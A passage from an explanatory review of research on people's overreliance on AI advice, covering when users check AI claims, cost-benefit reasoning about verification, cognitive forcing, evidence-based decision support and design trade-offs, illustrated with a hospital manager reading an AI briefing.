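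Every participant saw eight emails that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. People without AI were right 76% of the time, people who saw only its verdict 81%, and people who also saw the features 83%. The difference between the last two was not significant. On the emails that the model got wrong, though, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. That is a large gain on the cases that matter most for overreliance, but the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.047). It could not change overall accuracy much because the model got only two of the ten emails wrong.

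Some participants could also correct a feature and see how the prediction changed, but in this study they were no more accurate overall than those who couldn't. Whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, so it isn't always clear what needs correcting. The second study used photographs of two sparrow species and features such as a striped chest, which most people can see even if they can't name the species.

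Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models improve on a verdict alone only when the task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify, and people actively use the controls. The first two conditions are close to the rule, since people can do an easy task themselves, and features that are hard to identify take effort to check. The third matters because even an easy check doesn't help people who don't make it.

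*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, shows how the same explanation can both inform and persuade. In it, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's recommendation, and answered again. About half also saw how much features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. This explanation is only partly checkable, because a reader can easily see that a feature counted for a lot but needs some knowledge of car prices to judge whether it should have counted for that much.

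Matschak and colleagues found that people who saw explanations considered the AI more transparent, and greater transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But transparency was also associated with believing that the AI was competent and with holding it responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more of these switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes by following good advice.

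Only the explanations were randomly assigned, however. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the twelve decisions, so those who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust in it as a way to make sense of their choices. If the responsibility effect is real, the manager has a reason to be careful even with a good explanation. She may check the letter count in Reply 2, find it correct, and then feel that the rest of the briefing is the tool's responsibility.

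## When people check and when they accept

Even an easy check takes time, so whether the manager makes it depends on what she expects to gain. Checking a claim pays if:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and C is the verification cost. (This d is a simple probability, not the d' of signal detection theory.)

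Suppose a hospital employee is reading a briefing from an AI tool, and one in ten of the tool's claims is wrong. A check finds 60% of errors and takes £20 worth of her time, and an undetected error costs the hospital £500. The expected gain from checking a claim is 0.10 × 0.6 × £500 = £30, so the check is worth making. If the briefing's polish leads her to halve her estimate of the error rate to 5%, the gain seems to be only £15, and she skips the check. The actual error rate is still 10%, so each skipped check costs the hospital £10 on average.

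With these figures, checking breaks even when p is £20 ÷ (0.6 × £500), or 6.7%. Overtrust changes whether she checks only if it lowers her estimate of p from above 6.7% to below it. She would stop checking if her estimate fell from 8% to 6%, but not if it fell from 40% to 20%.

People can also skip checks without overtrusting the tool. The manager may think an error is quite likely but expect a check to miss it or take all afternoon. She may also have little to lose herself. If a wrong claim about patients' preferences will mainly inconvenience patients, the L she has in mind could be far smaller than the true L.

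### Whether people respond to cost and reward

Hardly anyone calculates p × d × L before opening a link, but people do seem to respond to its terms. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The studies varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the AI's explanations and the pay, and all three affected overreliance. According to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, people overrelied less when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned more.

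An earlier workshop paper by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reports a study of 340 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on difficult tasks but not on easy ones. An explanation saves people little effort on an easy task, which may be why explanations made no difference in some other experiments.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that overreliance isn't an inevitable result of how people think. By contrast, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. This view led them to test ways of forcing people to reflect.

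Both could be true. The manager might weigh the effort of checking once, decide that her tool isn't worth checking, and apply that rule to every later briefing. Her rule would be a response to effort, but it would also lead her to skip a claim on which an error could cost £50,000. The maze studies support the idea that effort and reward matter, but they don't show that people reading a long document decide claim by claim how much to check.

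### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a printer and its ink cost £110 together, and the printer costs £100 more than the ink. Many people first think the ink costs £10, but it costs £5.

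Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and were then free to give any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short rationale each time. In Study 1, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Study 3 had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. All 450 also answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

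| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers followed, among those consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

In Study 1, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those with access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, a difference of 11.7 points. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about 51%, only roughly 5 points better than without AI, so they were about 6 points more overconfident.

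In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. A time limit raises C in the inequality, because checking leaves less time for solving. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People under time pressure therefore still did much better with correct advice than without any.

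The time limit didn't clearly make people more willing to accept wrong advice. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% without a limit. But when Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, they found that time pressure had lowered the rate at which people corrected wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. Time pressure seems mainly to have made it harder for people to correct the chatbot.

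The bonus and feedback in Study 3 helped people tell good advice from bad. People followed far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones (92.2%, up from 87.6%). By a rough calculation from these rates, sensitivity (d') rose from 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion, which measures overall willingness to follow advice, only moved from −1.00 to −0.81. Random hedges worked less well because they mostly made people more cautious.

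But the bonus and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles without AI. Wrong advice left accuracy 12 points below what people managed alone in the group that got neither, and 19 points below in the group that got both. These comparisons are imprecise, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but nothing in them suggests that wrong advice had stopped doing harm. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and feedback together, so they can't tell which one helped.

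### Surrender or reasonable deference?

Shaw and Nave interpret their results as *cognitive surrender*, in which people stop deliberating and adopt the AI's answer as their own. The figure that seems to support this best overstates the AI's influence. People followed 79.8% of the wrong answers in Study 1, but the planted errors were answers that many people give unaided. Someone who already thought the ink cost £10 before the chatbot gave the same answer is counted as having followed it.

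The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often wrong advice replaced a correct answer. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where participants didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy on the others by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, participants gave that answer in about 80, but would otherwise have answered correctly in only about 27 of them. That is still a lot of overreliance, though about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

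Following the chatbot may also have been sensible. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that is more accurate on average can be the best choice. A participant who gets 46% of such puzzles right and expects ChatGPT to get 90% right should follow it. Participants had no reason to suspect that someone had instructed the chatbot to be wrong half the time.

However, these errors were unusually easy to catch. If the ink costs £10, the printer costs £110 and the total is £120, a check that takes seconds. People who skip a check that easy will probably skip harder ones too. Feedback didn't end the problem, although people had few chances to learn from it. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six AI-assisted puzzles, and participants consulted it on about half of the six, so a typical participant would have seen it fail only once or twice.

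Shaw and Nave classify every instance of following the chatbot's wrong answer as surrender, so someone who studied the rationale and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. The experiments are good evidence of overreliance, but they don't show that participants had stopped thinking.

### How often people question AI in ordinary use

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that users questioned the AI in 28.7% of exchanges where they were responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users either asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin took 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025, and had a language model classify the replies. The percentage is based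 on the 368,644 pairs that involved a checkable claim or recommendation.

It's hard to say whether 28.7% is too low, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. The records also don't include clicks on links or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up an answer, confirmed it and carried on counts as having accepted it. The analysis leaves out the last answer in each conversation, because no message follows it, but that may be the answer the user acted on. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index has a similar gap. When the model classified a reply as checking or disputing, a human reviewer agreed about nine times in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

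Users varied widely in how often they questioned answers. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned 71% or more of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One plausible reason is that users can tell without extra effort that code is wrong when it doesn't run, while nothing similar alerts them to a wrong figure in a briefing.

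Biswas and Lin also found that the AI often referred to evidence without giving readers a way to inspect it. Of the answers that users could have checked, 31.9% mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained an explicit link. A small audit found that only about two thirds of the phrases the software flagged as attributions were actually attributions, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The collections were also missing some links that users may have seen, so the true share with links was probably higher than 1.33%.

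In these conversations, users questioned answers that invoked an authority, with a phrase such as "research shows", more often than other answers. This is evidence against the idea that such phrases usually discourage questions, which they could do by lowering a reader's estimate of p while leaving C unchanged. It doesn't prove that the phrases made users suspicious, since the AI may use them more on topics where people already have doubts.

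### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

A hospital usually can't tell from the finished work how carefully someone read the AI's answer, but it might learn something by watching how she works. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with an AI based on GPT-4, a model from before 2025. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in the desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted believable errors in the AI's answers and measured how far those errors affected the finished work. They then grouped similar stretches of activity and looked for the ones that went with high or low overreliance:

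| Activity | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | – | Read the task closely before using the AI |
| Copying | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Using the AI's ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read it once, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks | Went to particular words and changed them |
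| Doubting the AI | Paused, questioned it, then accepted its answer | – |

The last row describes nine people who did notice that something might be wrong. They asked the AI about it, and one said afterwards that "it convinced me". Their doubt raised p, but the check they chose had a d close to zero because Liu and colleagues had instructed the AI to defend its errors. An ordinary model might have changed its answer, but models sometimes change correct answers when questioned too, so asking the same model again is a poor check even without such instructions. Much of the checking that Biswas and Lin counted consisted of asking the same model again.

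Some of these signs are less informative than they look. Someone who pastes in a whole paragraph also pastes in any planted error it contains, so heavy copying is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to signal. Liu and colleagues also set a 15-minute limit and made the tasks hard enough that people needed the AI to finish. They point out that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. A hospital could reasonably respond to heavy copying by offering the person a quicker way to check, but shouldn't treat it as proof of carelessness.

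### Advice under an organisation's name

Patients who use a chatbot on a hospital's website might assume that someone has already checked its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to such tools, including customer-service bots, medical assistants and workplace knowledge systems. It distinguishes reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). A sceptical patient may still not check an answer, and one who does check may miss the error.

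Nearly all of the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. When a warning fails to reduce reliance, researchers therefore often can't tell why. People may not have believed the warning, may have believed it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error. Each of these failures would need a different remedy.

Organisations can easily add general warnings, but the evidence for them is weak. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and co-workers in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They also cite an experiment by Spearing and co-workers in which an intervention reduced people's general trust in AI but not the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better in a study by Cabrera and co-workers, improving both error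 detection and appropriate reliance. In terms of the inequality, a general warning raises p slightly for every claim, while a specific one raises it a lot for the few claims where a check is likely to be worthwhile.

An organisation can also undo its own warning by advertising the tool as reliable or already vetted. Researchers have hardly studied how much a familiar name on the screen adds to this effect. The name also affects who pays for errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. An organisation can therefore bear part of L even if it warns users in the small print that the tool can make mistakes.

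### Who is able to check

Expertise affects both the cost of checking and the share of errors caught. Suppose a hospital accountant can check a claim about costs using £10 worth of her time and would catch 90% of errors. With £500 at stake, checking is worthwhile if p, the chance that the claim is wrong, is above £10 ÷ (0.9 × £500), or 2.2%. A manager with no financial training might need £40 worth of time and catch 30% of errors, so checking is worthwhile for her only if p is above 27%. People who know less about a claim therefore have less reason to check it themselves, and it would make more sense for the manager to send it to the accountant.

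The evidence on expertise is limited. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more followed more. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of knowledge workers by H. P. Lee and co-workers, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and people with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. These self-reports don't show who caught more errors.

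Confidence in one's own knowledge, which isn't the same as expertise, didn't help people judge AI answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants to show that experts, too, can struggle to tell where AI performs poorly. Knowing a subject well helps people recognise an error once they look at it, but choosing which claims to check also takes some knowledge of how the tool fails.

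### What people learn from feedback

People might learn how much to check if they regularly found out whether the AI had been right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this with 1,511 people in total. Participants, whose pay depended on accuracy, read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI was a conventional prediction model that was right about 79% of the time. In half of the conditions, participants saw the actual outcome after each couple.

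Feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimates, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments. Their accuracy improved much less, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second.

Part of the reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, their final estimate would normally fall between the two. With feedback, people went beyond the AI's estimate in 21.34% of cases, compared with 8.48% without it. They also moved away from the AI's estimate more often, in 6.57% of cases compared with 3.17%. When people adopted the AI's advice and then saw that their own first estimate had been better, they trusted the AI less on the next couples and often went against its advice.

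This is probably too strong a reaction to a single outcome. Even if an AI's estimates are perfectly calibrated, about three in ten of the couples it rates at 70% won't want a second date. A person who loses trust after each of those cases is reacting to chance rather than to a flaw in the estimates.

Feedback seems to have worked better in Shaw and Nave's third study, where it came with a bonus. Their puzzles also had definite answers, so the feedback showed clearly whether the chatbot had been right. Most claims in a briefing are more like the dating task. If the hospital switches to text reminders and missed appointments fall by 20% instead of 38%, the manager will find out months later and won't know whether the briefing was wrong or the winter was mild.

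She also gets feedback mainly on the claims she checks. If she accepts a wrong figure and nobody notices, it will seem correct to her, so the tool will appear more reliable the less she checks.

### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

As AI tools improve, each remaining error may become more likely to get past the reader. One reason, which follows from the inequality, is that a lower error rate can make checking worth less than it costs. In the original figures, a check costs £20, finds 60% of errors and saves £500 for each one found. If a tool gets 8% of its claims wrong, checking is worth £24 per claim, so a manager who knows the error rate checks everything. Out of 1,000 claims, 80 are wrong, and she catches 48 and misses 32. If a better version gets 6% wrong, checking is worth only £18 per claim, so she stops, and all 60 errors reach the hospital's decisions, almost twice as many as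 before.

She hasn't made a mistake. With the old tool, checking cost £20,000 and the undetected errors cost £16,000. With the new one, the errors cost £30,000 and there are no other costs, so the hospital is £6,000 better off. The risk is that one of the 60 errors does far more than £500 worth of damage.

The same thing happens more gradually to someone who reads every claim and rejects the doubtful ones. In signal detection terms, a reader who wants to minimise damage should accept claims more readily as errors become rarer. If accepting a false claim does ten times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, her best criterion is:

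c = ln[10p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ d'

For a reader with a d' of 1.5, about the same as the two reviewers compared earlier, this gives the following results for 1,000 claims:

| False claims | Share of false claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 17 | 356 |
| 50 | 37% | 19 | 113 |
| 10 | 78% | 8 | 11 |

When the number of false claims drops from 200 to 50, slightly more of them get through than before. Nearly all the benefit of the better tool comes from the reviewer rejecting fewer correct claims. Even when only 10 claims in 1,000 are false, 8 of them get through. A hospital that relies on human review to catch the last few errors would miss most of them, even though its reviewer is as able as before and is behaving sensibly.

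These figures assume that the reader knows the true error rate, but experience with a good tool may lead her to underestimate it. If 10% of claims are wrong and a check finds 60% of errors, she has a 29% chance of finding nothing in 20 checks. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 79%. After 20 checks that find no errors, she could easily conclude that there are none. If developers have already fixed the obvious errors, the remaining ones may also be harder to spot, which would lower d.

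Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The strength of the effect for readers of AI-written analysis is less clear, because neither Shaw and Nave nor Ahn and colleagues compared a more accurate AI with a less accurate one. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so their experiments, like other tests with frequent errors, may understate overreliance on a more accurate tool.

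## Whether, when and how to show the AI's recommendation

The hospital manager's briefing opens with "Recommendation: move to text reminders", so she knows the AI's answer before she has read any evidence. The tool's designer had other options:

| Design | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Recommendation at once | Reads the recommendation, then the reasons for it |
| Own answer first | Records whether she would switch to texts, then sees the recommendation |
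| On request | Starts with the question and the hospital's data, and clicks a button if she wants the recommendation |
| No recommendation | Names an option, such as keeping letters for older patients, and gets evidence for and against it |

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, order decision-support designs by how much of the analysis the machine does. They argue that an immediate recommendation turns the person into a supervisor, who has to reason backwards from the answer to decide whether it makes sense. Someone who answers first does some independent thinking, but still has to reason backwards once the recommendation appears, and may cling to the first answer. The paper has no data, but other researchers have tested most of these designs.

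### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about the high-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photo.

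Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
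| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The averages therefore imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy by almost 4 points.

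Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users, though the averages show a fairly mild one. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust and willingness to use the system didn't fall significantly. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less, and much of the case for a trade-off comes from this correlation. It could simply mean that people who noticed the errors thought less of the AI.

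Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among those with a high need for cognition, forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. But both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points respectively, which weakens the evidence for unequal benefits. Only the group with a high need for cognition reported lower trust and less desire to use the forcing designs.

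Another way to make people think is to leave gaps in the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of partial explanations, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where people can check the explanation directly, it seems better to show them all of it.

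### Giving evidence instead of an answer

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, which still comes with a justification for one answer and little help in assessing the others. He proposes *hypothesis-driven support*, in which the person chooses which options to examine and the tool gives evidence for and against each, usually without recommending any.

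His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. The doctor picks one to explore. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at another diagnosis the same way.

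Miller argues that this suits how good decision makers already work. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives only reasons for its own recommendation makes that evidence harder to find.

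Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this design using *weight of evidence*. In its usual form, the weight of a piece of evidence is:

Weight of evidence = ln[P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. If bleeding were twice as common in basal cell carcinoma as in other lesions, its weight would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If itching were half as common, its weight would be about −0.69. In the experiments, people who used the hypothesis-driven design made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, the hypothesis-driven group rejected slightly more good advice than people who saw a recommendation.

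Miller accepts that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design probably takes more effort. When he described the two approaches at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred the adviser who gives evidence, but stating a preference takes little effort. The tool would also still have a lot of influence, because it would select which diagnoses to highlight and what counts as evidence. Nor would withholding the recommendation correct a false claim. In the manager's briefing, the unsupported 38% fall in missed appointments would move to the list of evidence in favour of texts.

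Le and colleagues calculated their evidence from a statistical model, so their result may not carry over to a chatbot that writes a case for each side. When ChatGPT did this in Si and colleagues' experiment, people became more cautious but hardly more discerning.

### How a recommendation changes the standard of evidence

Benk and Miller compared designs with and without a recommendation. Their 290 participants in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The puzzles included misleading words, such as Mars, which could belong with planets or chocolate bars. The AI's advice came from GPT-4, a pre-2025 model, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

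One group had no AI, and the others used four different designs. Accuracy and sensitivity (d') didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the decision criterion did:

| Design | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

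The criterion here measures how much evidence people needed before saying a theme was present, not how readily they accepted the AI's advice. All the designs with a recommendation lowered it, and the drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. In the groups given a plain recommendation or one with an explanation, the criterion also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

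Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but a lower criterion isn't always worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, where zero is neutral. If their sensitivity were 1, they would find 25% of the real themes and wrongly report 5% of the false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. If half the themes were real, accuracy would rise slightly. But if each puzzle were a decision about whether to accuse someone of a crime, they would accuse almost twice as many innocent people.

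The results also leave some doubt about whether withholding the recommendation protects people's standards. The design without one didn't differ significantly from no AI, but that doesn't show it differs from a plain recommendation. The gap between −0.09 and −0.19 is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. The evidence against showing a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer.

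People took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with a plain one, a difference of about 33 minutes over 100 decisions. Sensitivity improved most from the first half of the experiment to the second in the group without a recommendation, so they may have spent some of the extra time learning the task.

Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices. They found that people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but a similar criterion. However, the participants were lay people doing word puzzles, and a doctor or an accountant might react differently to a recommendation in their own field.

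It's also unclear why accuracy improved in Le and colleagues' experiments but not in this one. The studies used different tasks and evidence, and evidence may help more when it tells people something they couldn't have worked out themselves. Miller, who proposed the approach, co-wrote both studies, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

### Designs that demand more from the user

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways to support people choosing meals for managing diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one kind of support. The support was a text explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the user's own confidence ratings, questions from the AI to prompt reflection, or a chart of how well the user and the AI had done so far.

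Before any of this support appeared, answering first didn't seem to make people selective about which AI advice to accept. They switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong first answer only 42% of the time when the AI was right.

Participants liked the demanding designs least. The reflective questions averaged 3.9 for ease and usefulness, compared with 5.4 for text explanations. The questions and the request for confidence ratings also scored lower than text explanations on trust and comfort. But lower trust can be justified, as it was for one participant who saw the questions and complained that the AI kept reporting pizza on a plate that clearly had none.

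The paper gives conflicting accounts of which designs improved accuracy, and its text and results table differ on which one significantly reduced trust. Showing the AI's confidence is the only design it consistently reports as improving accuracy. That result still needs to be replicated, because each design was tested with 18 people and everyone answered each question three times in the same order.

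### Adapting to how much the user trusts the AI

A tool could save the demanding steps for times when the user seems too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first published in 2025) with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's advice and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

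When trust was above 8, the adaptive tool added a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This cut overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was below 5, the tool added reasons in favour of its answer, and people rejected good advice less often. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw any.

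Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a 10-second pause after the advice appeared, which reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, they delayed the advice by 10 seconds and showed the message "AI is thinking", but this didn't make people more willing to accept good advice.

They then repeated the main test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Sixty people answered science questions, half with the adaptive version. These figures cover cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's:

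| | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The method gives users no warning about the errors the model made most consistently. The model answered each question ten times, and the counter-explanation came from a run that had reached the other answer. If all ten runs agreed on a wrong answer, there was no counter-explanation to show.

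The comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the adaptive version can change people's trust and therefore which of their answers count as "high trust". The bigger practical problem is that a tool at work would have no direct measure of its user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier events, such as how often the AI had been right, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. A hospital could ask its managers to rate their trust after every briefing, but they would probably get tired of answering. The hospital should tell them that the tool adapts to their trust, since the same technique could make people trust a bad tool.

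Other evidence on language models is limited. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answers. But *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most methods for reducing overreliance target choices between right and wrong answers. They may suit writing less well, because people want to work without interruption. The idea that they would work for a four-paragraph briefing is an inference.

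### What friction costs

Any step that slows people down can make them reject correct advice. How much this matters depends on the AI's error rate and the stakes. In the meal experiment, forcing gained roughly 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost roughly 5 when it was right. With those figures, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing does more good than harm only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. These thresholds leave out the user's time, and a 30-second wait on 40 recommendations a day takes 20 minutes.

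People can also click through a forcing step without thinking. A manager can type anything when she has to enter her own answer, or read her email when she has to wait 30 seconds. Sessions in the meal experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so they couldn't show whether the benefit would persist over months of daily use.

Finally, people may stop using the tool. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures against overreliance often make tools less usable and less satisfying. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, quotes one expert who expects people to abandon demanding tools in routine work but thinks professionals may accept them in medicine or law. Short experiments can't test this well, because participants are paid to finish. If a hospital's managers switched to an ordinary chatbot, they would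 lose whatever protection the hospital's own tool gave them.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision. That requires a way to predict those cases, such as a confidence score that the hospital has checked against real outcomes.

### Choosing a design

Nobody in these studies compared all the designs across different stakes, time limits and error rates, so the following guide is a judgement based on their results:

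| Stakes | Time available | Tool's error rate | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Low | Show the recommendation at once |
| Low | Any | High | Show it on request, or not at all until the tool improves |
| High | Short | Low | Show it at once, with a pause or a counter-explanation on doubtful cases |
| High | Short | High | Don't show it |
| High | Ample | Low | Ask for the user's own answer first |
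| High | Ample | High or unknown | Withhold it and give evidence for and against each option |

Whether an error rate counts as "low" or "high" depends on the stakes, as the thresholds of 21% and 2.6% show. The first row fits Holmberg and colleagues' view that a lot of automation can be acceptable when little is at stake. The last row fits Miller's design, which he intends for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore.

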